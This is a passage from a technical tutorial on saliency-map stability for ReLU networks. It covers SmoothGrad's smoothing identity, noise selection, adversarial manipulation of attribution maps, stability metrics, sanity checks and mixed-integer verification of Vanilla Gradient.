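where E stands for the expected value over the noise. This function is the network blurred by a Gaussian, in the way that an image editor blurs a picture by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Differentiating both sides gives

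∂fσ/∂xᵢ (x) = E[∂f/∂xᵢ (x + ε)]

and the right-hand side is the expected SmoothGrad score. The only delicate step is moving the derivative inside the average. For a ReLU network this is valid because the slopes of f have a fixed upper limit and the noise has zero probability of landing exactly on a border, where the derivative does not exist. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, state the identity as a proposition. It holds only for the signed average. The average of absolute values is not, in general, the gradient of any blurred network.

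The blurred network is smooth even though f has corners. Writing u = x + ε moves x out of the network and into the bell-shaped noise density, which has derivatives of every order. Differentiating the density gives a second formula for the same score:

∂fσ/∂xᵢ (x) = E[f(x + ε) × εᵢ] / σ²

This is the covariance between the class score and the noise in feature i, divided by σ², and it contains no gradient of f. Agarwal and colleagues used it to show that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME have the same expected map when both use the same Gaussian noise. LIME fits a linear model to the class scores of perturbed inputs. They also proved that the rate at which the expected map changes with the input is at most proportional to the largest gradient divided by σ.

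The running network allows an exact calculation. The sum of the two noise entries is normally distributed with standard deviation σ√2, so the unit is on with probability

Φ((x1 + x2 − 1)/(σ√2))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. Both expected scores equal this probability. With σ = 0.5, they are 0.921 at (1, 1), 0.802 at (0.8, 0.8) and 0.5 on the border. Moving from (0.499, 0.499) to (0.501, 0.501), which changes each Vanilla Gradient score from 0 to 1, now changes each score only from 0.499 to 0.501.

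The expected scores describe fσ, which differs from the network that makes the predictions. At (0.3, 0.3) the class score is flat, so the Vanilla Gradient map is (0, 0), but both expected SmoothGrad scores are 0.286 because some noisy copies cross the border. SmoothGrad also does not satisfy completeness, because at (1, 1) its scores add up to 1.84, while f rises by 1 from the baseline (0, 0).

The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports a dissenting conclusion by Seo and colleagues that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient of the prediction function. The identity above contradicts this for the expected map. Their conclusion is true in the narrow sense that a finite average on a ReLU network still has jumps, although averaging shrinks each copy's jump to 1/n of its original size.

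### How many copies to use

*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proves that the average over n copies is an unbiased estimate of the expected map and converges to it as n grows. Adding copies reduces sampling error, but it cannot correct a poor choice of σ, because the expected map depends on σ.

For each feature, the standard deviation of the partial derivative across the noisy copies, divided by √n, estimates the sampling error. This standard error requires no further backward passes. At (1, 1) in the running network, with σ = 0.5 and n = 50, it is √(0.921 × 0.079/50), or about 0.038. On the border it is 0.071. Reducing it to 0.01 at (1, 1) takes about 725 copies, even though a heatmap may stop changing visibly at 50. VarGrad, a related method, displays the variance of the partial derivatives as a saliency map, which highlights features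 with locally unstable gradients.

Frozen noise makes comparisons between inputs more precise. The expected scores at (1, 1) and (0.8, 0.8) differ by 0.119. With 50 fresh vectors for each input, the standard error of the measured difference is 0.068. If both inputs use the same 50 vectors, the standard error falls to 0.046, because much of the sampling error is common to both maps and cancels.

For a whole map, Agarwal and colleagues give a general bound. If G is the greatest length of the gradient and d the number of features, a number of copies proportional to

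(G/t)² × ln(d/δ)

keeps the average within distance t of the expected map with probability at least 1 − δ. The number grows only logarithmically with the number of features, but halving t quadruples it. The bound leaves the constant unspecified, so it gives no usable value of n. In their experiments, SmoothGrad and the LIME variant agreed after about 100 copies, and SmoothGrad's changes between neighbouring inputs levelled off after about 200. These were small networks with 10 units per hidden layer and between 2 and 15 input features, so the figures may not carry over to image classifiers.

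### How much noise to add

More noise spreads a jump over a wider area, so the map changes more slowly near a border but differs more from Vanilla Gradient. The table below gives exact expected values for the running network, where both features always have equal scores. The boxes have radius 0.2, and "largest change" means the largest difference in a score between the centre and any point in the box.

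| σ | Score at (0.6, 0.6) | Difference from Vanilla Gradient there | Largest change in the box around (0.6, 0.6) | Largest change in the box around (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Vanilla Gradient) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Around (0.6, 0.6), noise of σ = 0.5 reduces the largest change from 1 to 0.22. Around (1, 1), where Vanilla Gradient is constant, the same noise raises the largest change from 0 to 0.12, because smoothing spreads the border's effect into the box. Smoothing lowers the worst change over all inputs but can make the map less stable at inputs far from any border. With very large σ, the map is stable but useless, because every score approaches 0.5 and hardly depends on the input.

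Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, describe the choice of noise as a trade-off between stability and fidelity. They use "fidelity" to mean closeness to the unsmoothed map, which is different from correctly describing the network's reasoning. They use "stability" to mean how little the map for a fixed image changes when one training example changes, and they state that this does not imply robustness to adversarial changes in the image.

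They prove two upper bounds. The bound on the training-related change shrinks as σ grows, while the bound on the loss of fidelity grows in proportion to σ. The fidelity bound cannot hold for all inputs of a ReLU network. In the running network, just past the border, Vanilla Gradient gives (1, 1) and the expected SmoothGrad map is close to (0.5, 0.5). With a smaller σ, the same gap appears closer to the border.

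Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet50 image classifiers on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images and compared the two networks' maps of the same test images. For smoothing, they used 15 percent noise and 100 copies. With Vanilla Gradient, smoothing raised the average structural similarity, a measure on which identical images score 1, from 0.163 to 0.227. The overlap between the 500 highest-scoring pixels in each map rose from 0.061 to 0.122, where 1 means identical sets. With Integrated Gradients, similarity rose from 0.270 to 0.326 and overlap from 0.085 to 0.163.

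The gains are consistent, but the maps remain far apart, and the gains depend on the measure and the networks. Smoothing left the similarity between the Vanilla Gradient maps of two newer designs, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, unchanged at 0.201 and lowered the similarity between their Integrated Gradients maps from 0.268 to 0.242, although pixel overlap rose for both methods. Ye and Farnia recommend less smoothing for finding the cause of a particular misclassification, where fidelity matters more, and more smoothing for studying patterns that should hold across trained networks.

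### Noise that leaves the valid range

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it can push a pixel below black or above white. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested 1,000 ImageNet images with 20 percent noise and 50 copies of each image. They found that 12.62 percent of the noisy pixel values fell outside the valid range, and every image was affected. Such values did not appear in the network's training data, so its gradients at those values may have little to do with how it classifies photographs.

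Their alternative, AdaptGrad, gives each feature its own noise level:

σᵢ = (distance from xᵢ to the nearer end of the range) / (√2 × erf⁻¹((1 + c)/2))

Here erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, and c is a confidence level. They recommend c = 0.95, which makes the denominator about 2.24. For pixel values from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel then gets σᵢ = 0.22, a pixel at 0.1 gets 0.045, and a fully black or white pixel gets no noise. At most 2.5 percent of the noisy values for any pixel fall outside this range.

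Zhou and colleagues found that AdaptGrad's maps looked clearer and were more concentrated on a few pixels. On the VGG16 classifier, the sparseness scores were 0.542 for Vanilla Gradient, 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.561 for AdaptGrad. But AdaptGrad also adds less total noise for many images, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from staying within the range. Sparseness doesn't measure stability, either.

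AdaptGrad has a serious drawback for stability. The blur identity relies on the noise being the same for every input, but AdaptGrad's noise depends on the image and vanishes at the ends of the range. In the running network with valid values from 0 to 1, the expected AdaptGrad scores are about 0.01 at (0.999, 0) and about 0.99 at (1, 0.001). This jump is almost as large as Vanilla Gradient's because both features have almost no noise at these inputs. With SmoothGrad at σ = 0.5, the two scores differ by about 0.001.

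### Smoothing Integrated Gradients

The same averaging works for other saliency maps. To smooth Integrated Gradients, a user makes n noisy copies of the input, computes an Integrated Gradients map for each copy and averages the maps. With m steps along each line, this takes n × m gradients, or 5,000 for 50 copies and 100 steps. Smilkov and colleagues found that the combined maps looked more coherent.

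The smoothed scores satisfy a modified form of completeness. Each noisy copy's scores add up to f(x + ε) − f(x′), so the smoothed scores have an expected sum of fσ(x) − f(x′). In the running network at (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0) and σ = 0.5, the blurred class score fσ(x) is 1.025, and the expected map is (0.513, 0.513), compared with (0.5, 0.5) without noise.

A user can also add noise to the points on the line and leave the endpoints fixed, which amounts to applying Integrated Gradients to the blurred network. One noise vector per point gives an unbiased estimate of the m-step sum using only m gradients, but the estimate is noisier than with n vectors per point. The expected scores in this version add up to fσ(x) − fσ(x′), so the two procedures need separate stability guarantees.

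The extra computation does not always produce a better map. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) compares SmoothGrad with a procedure that takes less computation, which computes a single map and then averages neighbouring pixels in it. The test images were grids of several pictures, and a good map had to place its scores on the picture that contained the chosen class. When both methods smoothed Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad with 15 copies located that picture less well than pixel averaging did, even at the best noise level between 1 and 30 percent. However, pixel averaging can only improve the appearance of one map. If that map jumps at a border between activation regions, the averaged map generally jumps too.

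More recent methods avoid repeated sampling. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the on/off decisions in the backward pass with gradual ones that have a closed formula, and users can also combine its method with SmoothGrad. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) changes the network itself. Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately perturbed images, made the network's saliency maps sparser and more stable when the input changed. But it could also make the maps change when the prediction stayed the same and the class scores barely moved. Adding a Gaussian filter to an intermediate layer reduced this side effect. Users can compute a map for such a network without noisy copies of the image, but someone has to retrain the network first.

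## How to state the stability property and try to break it

Nobody can check a claim that a saliency map is stable until it specifies four things: which nearby inputs it covers, whether the prediction must stay the same, how to measure the distance between two maps, and how large that distance may be. Once someone has made these choices, stability around an input x is a statement that is either true or false:

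D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ τ for every y in P(x) with class(y) = class(x)

M(x) is the saliency map at x, P(x) is the perturbation set, D is the distance between maps and τ is the threshold. The condition on the class is optional. M includes every setting of the method, such as the baseline and the number of steps for Integrated Gradients, or the frozen noise for SmoothGrad. Both maps must explain the same class, normally the one the network predicts at x. Otherwise the maps may differ only because they explain different classes.

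### Which inputs count

A box limits the change in each feature, and a Euclidean ball limits the straight-line distance. In the running network, f(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), a box of radius 0.12 around the input (0.6, 0.6) contains (0.48, 0.48), where the unit is off. A ball of the same radius contains no such point, because the border where the unit turns off is 0.141 away. The two sets differ far more for images. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 features, so the corners of a box are 388 times as far from its centre as its faces are.

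Changes in brightness or rotation form much thinner sets, since a single number describes each change, but they also reach further. Brightening an image by 0.3 moves every pixel by 0.3, well outside a box of radius 0.03. For rotations, the formula should rotate M(x) before comparing it with the map of the rotated image, because a good map should turn with the image. If (0.9, 0.5) is a two-pixel image, half a turn makes it (0.5, 0.9), and the Integrated Gradients map with baseline (0, 0) goes from (0.257, 0.143) to (0.143, 0.257). A pixel-by-pixel comparison without that rotation would show a change of 0.114 in each score, although the scores have only moved with their pixels.

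Whether a map counts as stable can depend on whether the property compares only points with the same predicted class. Suppose f is the score of the first class and a second class always scores 0.1. At (0.6, 0.6), f is 0.2, so the model predicts the first class. Within the box of radius 0.2, Vanilla Gradient changes from (1, 1) to (0, 0) at the points where f is 0, but the model predicts the second class at all of them. The map is therefore stable under the same-class condition but unstable without it. If the second class always scored −0.1, the prediction would never change and the condition would make no difference.

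### Distances between maps

The most direct distance is the largest change in any single score. Cosine similarity treats the two maps as vectors and compares only their directions, so it equals 1 when one map is a positive multiple of the other. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features that the two maps have in common, and Spearman's rank correlation compares how the maps rank all the features. For these three similarity measures, D can be one minus the similarity.

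These distances can disagree about the same network. The table gives exact Integrated Gradients maps for the running network with baseline (0, 0).

| Change of input | Map before | Map after | Largest change | Cosine similarity | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1) to (1.02, 0.85) | (0.655, 0.545) | (0.475, 0.395) | 0.18 | 1 | 1 |
| (1.01, 1) to (1, 1.01) | (0.508, 0.502) | (0.502, 0.508) | 0.005 | 0.99995 | 0 |

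In the first row, the image becomes 15 percent dimmer and both scores shrink by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. In the second row, the scores hardly change, but the order of the features reverses. A limit of 0.1 on the largest score change rejects the first pair and accepts the second, while a requirement that the top feature stay the same does the reverse.

A limit on each score suits verification best, because it is a pair of linear inequalities, like those in the Vanilla Gradient encoding. Cosine similarity is undefined when a map is all zeros, which happens with Vanilla Gradient wherever the example network's unit is off. It can also be too lenient. The two expected SmoothGrad scores on this network are always equal, so any two such maps have a cosine similarity of 1, however much the scores change.

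Top-k overlap has the opposite fault on images, as Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*. If every high score moves by one pixel, the overlap can fall sharply even though the heatmap looks almost the same to a person. The paper instead counts a top pixel as matched if it lies in a small window around a top pixel of the other map. For one attacked photograph of a flower, the ordinary overlap between the 1,000 highest Integrated Gradients scores was 0.14. With a window of 5 by 5 pixels, it rose to 0.40 or 0.62, depending on which map the windows were placed on.

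The window size also needs a limit, because enlarging the window can never lower the score. On MNIST, the matched share under attack rose from about 40 percent to over 90 percent with windows of 3 by 3 pixels and k = 100. But 100 such windows contain up to 900 positions, and an MNIST image has only 784 pixels, so some of that rise may come from a lenient measure.

### How an attack searches for a violation

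An attack searches for the permitted input that makes D as large as possible. If D exceeds τ at the input it finds, the stability statement is false, and anyone can confirm this by computing two maps. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, posed the problem this way for a box, requiring the predicted class to stay the same. Their attack starts at x, computes how D changes with each feature, takes a small step that increases D, moves the input back into the box if the step took it outside, and repeats.

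This fails at once for Vanilla Gradient on a ReLU network. The map is constant inside an activation region, so the derivative of D is zero and gives no direction. The standard remedy is to replace each ReLU during the search with softplus, a smooth approximation:

softplus(z) = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βz))

A larger β makes the curve closer to a ReLU. With β = 10, the scores of the running network at (0.6, 0.6) are 0.88 and fall at a rate of 1.05 as either feature falls. The attack therefore lowers both features and soon crosses the border, beyond which the original network's map is (0, 0). With β = 100, the rate is 0.0000002, so this closer approximation gives the attack almost no guidance. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) raised β from 10 to 100 during most of their searches. The final check always uses the original network.

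As with random testing, an attack that finds nothing proves nothing. Take the one-feature network

5 × max(0, x − 0.304) − 5 × max(0, x − 0.305)

The network's Vanilla Gradient score is 5 between 0.304 and 0.305 and 0 elsewhere. An attack that starts at x = 0.25 and uses softplus with β = 10 and steps of 0.01 moves toward this strip until it reaches 0.30. Its next step passes over the strip to 0.31, and it then alternates between those two points forever. Smaller steps would find this strip, but they would miss a narrower one.

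### The first attacks on saliency maps

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou tested Vanilla Gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift on 512 ImageNet photographs that the SqueezeNet classifier labelled correctly. They allowed each pixel value to change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. One attack lowered the scores of the features that had ranked highest, a second moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third raised the scores in a chosen region. For a photograph of a trailer truck, the third attack moved the high scores to a cloud above the truck while the label stayed the same.

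For comparison, Ghorbani and colleagues also changed every pixel by plus or minus 8 at random. This reduced the average overlap of the top 1,000 pixels to under 30 percent for all three methods. The deliberate attacks had a much larger effect, and Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack. They also observed that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. The later work on pixel windows suggests that part of the drop in overlap under random noise comes from the measure.

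They traced the fragility to curvature and to the number of features. When an input moves by a small vector δ, the gradient of a smooth network changes by roughly Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. For a single smooth unit, if an attacker moves every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the relative change in each score is proportional to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weight vector has length 1 and its d entries are equal in size, that sum is √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR10 image and 388 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph. In their experiments, maps of CIFAR10 images were indeed harder to disturb than maps of ImageNet photographs.

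Dombrowski and colleagues showed that an attacker can also choose what the new map looks like. They minimised

‖M(y) − T‖² + γ × ‖g(y) − g(x)‖²

where T is the target map, g is the vector of all the network's outputs, and γ sets the balance between the two terms. In one example, the manipulated image's heatmap spelled out a sentence announcing that someone had manipulated it.

They ran the attack on 100 ImageNet photographs for each of six methods, including Vanilla Gradient and Integrated Gradients, with the VGG-16 classifier. In each run, the target was another photograph's map. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets, the predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output vector was about 0.001. Requiring an attack to preserve the class, or even to keep the probabilities nearly the same, therefore does little to prevent manipulation of the map. Results for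 Vanilla Gradient were similar on three other convolutional networks.

SmoothGrad maps were substantially harder to manipulate, even when the attack targeted the smoothed map directly. Maps computed with low-β softplus units in place of the ReLUs were also substantially harder to manipulate, and they take only one backward pass. Both results come from failed attacks, so a better search might still succeed.

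### Measurements on current architectures

Most of those networks were convolutional, so each unit in the early layers receives only a small patch of the image. Many current image networks are transformers, which exchange information between patches through attention weights. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* still lists as a known weakness of gradient maps that they can be manipulated without changing the label. *eXIAA* (2025) reports an attack on Vanilla Gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP that worked better on transformers. The attack makes 150 attempts per photograph, trying 50 combinations of settings with each of three images from the runner-up class.

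*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks, most of them transformers. It measured stability with Max-Sensitivity, the largest change in the map among sampled nearby inputs. It found that rankings of methods on convolutional networks do not reliably hold on transformers. Grad-CAM and a variant of it, which weight the features of a late layer by their gradients, were not very stable on transformers in which every patch attends to every other. Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, was consistently stable, but its maps located objects poorly.

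A stability measurement on one trained ResNet-50 may not apply to another, because stability depends on the trained weights as well as the architecture. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) studied a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and a transformer, ViT-B/16. They found that the stability of the networks' attribution maps depended strongly on training choices such as the learning rate, which most earlier work had not reported. Training changes that made gradient maps more stable often failed to do the same for maps of attention weights.

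### Measures without a threshold

Attacks with a fixed threshold give a yes or no for each input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, instead measured how much a map changes relative to the change in the input:

L(x) = the maximum of ‖M(x) − M(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖ over all y near x

The double bars stand for Euclidean length. This is a local version of the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. The table gives exact values for the running network over boxes of radius 0.2.

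| Map | L at (0.6, 0.6) | L at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradient | 10 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Expected SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.60 |

Vanilla Gradient has both the best and the worst value. Its value has no upper limit at inputs just past the border, and is already 1,000 at (0.501, 0.501). The other two maps have less extreme values.

Nobody can calculate L for a real network from a formula, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the maximum with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next input to try. They used a radius of 0.1 and allowed up to 200 computed maps per input for the gradient methods. Because the search is incomplete, it can underestimate L but not overestimate it.

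They applied the measure to Integrated Gradients but not to SmoothGrad. On 100 MNIST images, small perturbations significantly affected every method they tested, though gradient methods were generally steadier than methods such as LIME that rely on perturbed inputs. In one ImageNet example, the Vanilla Gradient map changed markedly although the probability of "bull mastiff" only fell from 0.7308 to 0.7307.

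The value of L depends on how an image is encoded, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call it unitless. Rescaling pixel values from 0–1 to 0–255, and adjusting the network to compensate, divides L by 255 for Integrated Gradients and by 65,025 for Vanilla Gradient. The second factor is larger because the rescaling also divides the partial derivatives by 255. Comparing L across methods can therefore be misleading.

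Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, used relative changes to make methods comparable. Their numerator divides the change in each score by the original score and takes the length of the resulting vector. Three measures differ in the denominator:

- Relative input stability divides by the relative change in the features.
- Relative representation stability divides by the relative change in a hidden layer.
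- Relative output stability divides by the change in the class scores before softmax.

Each metric takes the maximum over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, and lower values mean a more stable map. The last two exist because two similar inputs can activate quite different units, in which case an accurate map should change.

They tested seven methods, including one that assigned scores at random, on three tabular datasets of credit records, bail decisions and incomes. The networks had one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs. They drew 50 noisy neighbours for each of 100 test inputs. SmoothGrad was the most stable method on the representation and output measures, beating the others, including Integrated Gradients, by 12.7 percent on average. No method was completely stable. The networks were tiny compared with those used for image classification, and a sample of 50 neighbours can easily miss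 the worst one.

Relative change is also a poor measure for scores at or near zero. In the running example, moving the input from (0.51, 0.51) to (0.52, 0.52) raises each Integrated Gradients score from 0.01 to 0.02, a relative change of 100 percent, although the absolute change is only 0.01. With a black baseline, a black pixel's score is exactly zero, so its relative change is undefined without an extra rule.

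In *Is your explanation stable?* (2022), Gan, Ji and colleagues measured the standard deviation of each score under random noise. They argue that SmoothGrad's average is sensitive to extreme values when it uses few noisy copies. If nine copies give a partial derivative of 1 and a tenth gives 41, the average is 5 but the median is 1. Their alternative averages only the scores in a confidence interval around the median, and it was more stable than SmoothGrad in their tests.

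### Stable maps that ignore the network

A method that gives every feature a score of 1, whatever the network and the input, satisfies the stability statement for every perturbation set and every threshold, but it is useless as an explanation. Attention Rollout has a similar weakness despite its stability. Its formula contains no class score, so for a given image it produces the same map whether the class being explained is "dog" or "cat".

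An unstable map can still be correct. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that Vanilla Gradient correctly shows the network's sensitivity at both the original and the attacked image, and that the network itself changes sharply between them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola conclude that the right requirement depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a network may want the map to include its erratic reactions to background noise. But if the goal is to learn about the thing the network models, the user needs the features that matter consistently, so the map may have to be more stable than the network.

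*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two tests of whether a saliency map depends on the network at all. The model randomisation test replaces the trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down to the input. The data randomisation test trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 percent of them. In both tests, the map of a given image should change substantially, because the altered network lacks what the original learned. The paper applies the tests to Inception v3 on ImageNet and to smaller networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

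Vanilla Gradient passed. Guided Backpropagation, which also discards negative gradients on the way back through each ReLU, failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. In the test with shuffled labels, SmoothGrad's maps changed substantially, as Vanilla Gradient's did.

The result for Integrated Gradients depends on whether the map shows absolute or signed scores. After the weights in several blocks of Inception v3 were randomised, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the absolute scores still had a high rank correlation with the originals. For the signed scores, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Each score is the product of xᵢ − x′ᵢ and an average gradient. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ does not depend on the weights, so with a black baseline, dark pixels keep scores near zero in any network and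 the bright shape remains visible. Randomising the weights scrambles the signs of the average gradient. The scores therefore do depend on the network's weights, but a heatmap of absolute values can hide this. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake the map of a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one.

Later work disputed how much these tests reveal. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of model randomisation depends on the images and the task. It used images with several objects, only one of which determines the label, so that a trained network's map has a definite object to highlight. Vanilla Gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed this version, so it gave no reason to prefer either. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticised the variant that randomises layers from the output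 downwards.

Researchers still use that variant. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new transformer, HiT, and took the low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation as evidence that the maps reflect the features the network uses. But a large change only rules out a map that ignores the weights. A map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong features.

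## How to encode Vanilla Gradient as linear constraints

Attacks try only some of the permitted inputs, but for Vanilla Gradient on a ReLU network, a solver can cover all of them. The user writes the network, its backward pass and a violation of the stability property as a mixed-integer linear encoding, which is a set of linear inequalities in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. The solver looks for values that satisfy every inequality. Any solution contains an input at which the map changes too much. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the map is stable over the whole perturbation set.

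### The forward pass

Weighted sums are already linear equations, so only the ReLUs need extra work. Take a unit that receives z and outputs a, and suppose that z stays between a negative number l and a positive number u for every input in the perturbation set. With a variable d that may only be 0 or 1, four inequalities describe the unit:

a ≥ 0

a ≥ z

a ≤ u × d

a ≤ z − l × (1 − d)

If d = 1, the inequalities force a = z and rule out a negative z. If d = 0, they force a = 0 and rule out a positive z. So d indicates whether the unit is on, and the values of d for all the units form an activation pattern.

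The bounds l and u come from propagating the input features' ranges through the network. If the range of z lies entirely above zero, the unit is on for the whole perturbation set, so the user can set d to 1 and write a = z. If it lies entirely below zero, the user sets both to 0. Only units that might switch need a yes/no variable, so tighter ranges can shrink the problem considerably.

### The backward pass

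During backpropagation, each unit multiplies the gradient s that reaches it by its own d and passes on the product p = d × s. In the last hidden layer, s is the constant weight that connects the unit to the class score, so p is linear in d. In earlier layers, s depends on which later units are on, so p is a product of two variables, which linear inequalities can't contain.

But d can only be 0 or 1. If a fixed number M is at least as large as the absolute value of s, the following inequalities capture the product exactly:

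−M × d ≤ p ≤ M × d

s − M × (1 − d) ≤ p ≤ s + M × (1 − d)

When d = 0, the upper line gives p = 0, and the lower line only requires s to lie between −M and M, which already holds. When d = 1, the lower line gives p = s, and the upper line adds no further restriction. The gradient that reaches a unit one layer earlier is a weighted sum of these products, and each score in the map is a weighted sum of the products from the first layer. Because the forward and backward passes use the same d, the solver can't pair an input with a map that doesn't belong to it.

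The earlier example in which interval bounds were too loose, a network with one input x and three units, shows the encoding at work:

max(0, max(0, 4x) − max(0, 3x))

The gradient that reaches the outer unit is 1, so this unit passes back p3 = d3. The inner units receive the gradients s1 = p3 and s2 = −p3, and M = 1 is large enough for both. The map has a single score, 4p1 + 3p2. For x between 0.8 and 1.2, both inner units are on, so the input to the outer unit is 4x − 3x = x. Setting d3 = 0 would require x ≤ 0, which contradicts x ≥ 0.8. So d3 = 1, p1 = 1, p2 = −1, and the score is 4 − 3 = 1 throughout this range.

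A user can compute a safe M layer by layer, starting at the output. For each unit, the user multiplies the M of every unit it feeds by the absolute value of the connecting weight and adds up the results. If M is too small, the encoding excludes maps that occur, and the solver may certify a false property. If M is very large, the encoding is still mathematically exact, but solvers work with rounded numbers. For example, if M is 1,000,000 and the solver accepts d = 0.00001 as 0, the inequality p ≤ M × d allows p to be as large as 10 when it should be 0.

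A verifier that splits directly on each unit needs no M. It adds the linear equation p = s in the "on" case and p = 0 in the "off" case. Marabou splits cases this way, although it can also pass a mixed-integer encoding to an external solver, Gurobi. Standard network files contain only the forward pass, so the user has to supply the backward pass separately. Marabou's Python interface accepts hand-written constraints. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a job scheduler built on a graph neural network, which its analysts encoded by hand because it was hard to express in the usual file format.

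### Adding the violation

Let gᵢ(x) be the Vanilla Gradient score of feature i at the original input x, which the user computes beforehand. With a limit τ on the change in each score, a violation is an input y in the perturbation set for which some feature satisfies

gᵢ(y) − gᵢ(x) > τ or gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(y) > τ

An "or" between two constraints is not itself a linear constraint, so the simplest approach is to solve two problems per feature, or 1,568 for an MNIST image with 784 pixels. Solvers also don't accept strict inequalities such as "greater than τ". Maximizing and minimizing each gᵢ(y) avoids both difficulties, though it still takes two runs per feature. The results give the exact worst change in each score, which is more informative than a yes or no.

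A box adds two inequalities per feature, and requiring the class to stay the same adds one for every other class. A Euclidean ball needs a quadratic constraint, so it doesn't fit a purely linear encoding.

For the running network, f(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), the gradient reaching the unit is 1, so p = d and the map is (d, d). With τ = 0.5 and an original map of (1, 1), a violation requires d = 0. The table shows the result for the two boxes of radius 0.2.

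| | Box around (1, 1) | Box around (0.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Range of each feature | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Range of z | 0.6 to 1.4 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| What d = 0 requires | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 |
| Solver's answer | No solution, since x1 + x2 ≥ 1.6 | x = (0.4, 0.4), z = −0.2, a = 0, d = 0 |
| Conclusion | Stable | Unstable, with map (0, 0) at the returned input |

In the box around (1, 1), the range of z is enough to fix d at 1 before the solver starts. In the other box, the solver has to consider both values of d.

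### Why the yes/no variables are necessary

The class score of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant on each piece and jumps between pieces. Linear inequalities in continuous variables can't describe such a jump, because if two points satisfy them, so does the point halfway between. In the running example, the network gives the input (0.4, 0.4) the map (0, 0) and the input (0.8, 0.8) the map (1, 1). Any linear inequalities that allow both pairs also allow the input (0.6, 0.6) with the map (0.5, 0.5), which the network never produces.

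Letting d take any value between 0 and 1 gives a relaxation, an easier problem that has all the solutions of the original and usually some false ones. At (0.6, 0.6), z = 0.2, so a ≥ z gives a ≥ 0.2, and a ≤ 0.6 × d then only requires d ≥ 1/3. The relaxation therefore allows the map (1/3, 1/3) at an input whose real map is (1, 1).

Relaxations are still useful because they are fast to solve, and if a relaxation has no solution, neither does the original problem. Branch and bound, the usual method for solving a mixed-integer encoding, starts by solving the relaxation. If the solution has a fractional d, the solver sets that variable first to 0 and then to 1, and solves the two smaller relaxations. It repeats this until it finds a solution in which every d is 0 or 1, or rules out every branch.

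In one round on the three-unit network, the interval bounds −0.4 and 2.4 for the outer unit allow d3 = 1/3 in the relaxation at x = 0.8, which gives a score of 4/3 − 1 = 1/3. The real score is 1, so this looks like a violation if the limit on the change is 0.5. The solver then splits on d3. Setting d3 = 0 contradicts the forward constraints, and d3 = 1 gives a score of exactly 1, so a single split proves stability. With n undecided units, the solver may need up to 2ⁿ branches.

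### Inputs on the border

When z is exactly 0, the encoding allows both d = 0 and d = 1. On the line x1 + x2 = 1, the solver may return either (0, 0) or (1, 1) as the map, while software always returns the same one. This can't hide a violation, because the encoding always allows the software's map, but it can cause a false alarm. For example, the box of radius 0.1 around (0.6, 0.6) touches the line only at the corner (0.5, 0.5). If the software treats a unit with z = 0 as on, the map is (1, 1) throughout the box, but the solver can assign (0, 0) to that corner and report it as a counterexample.

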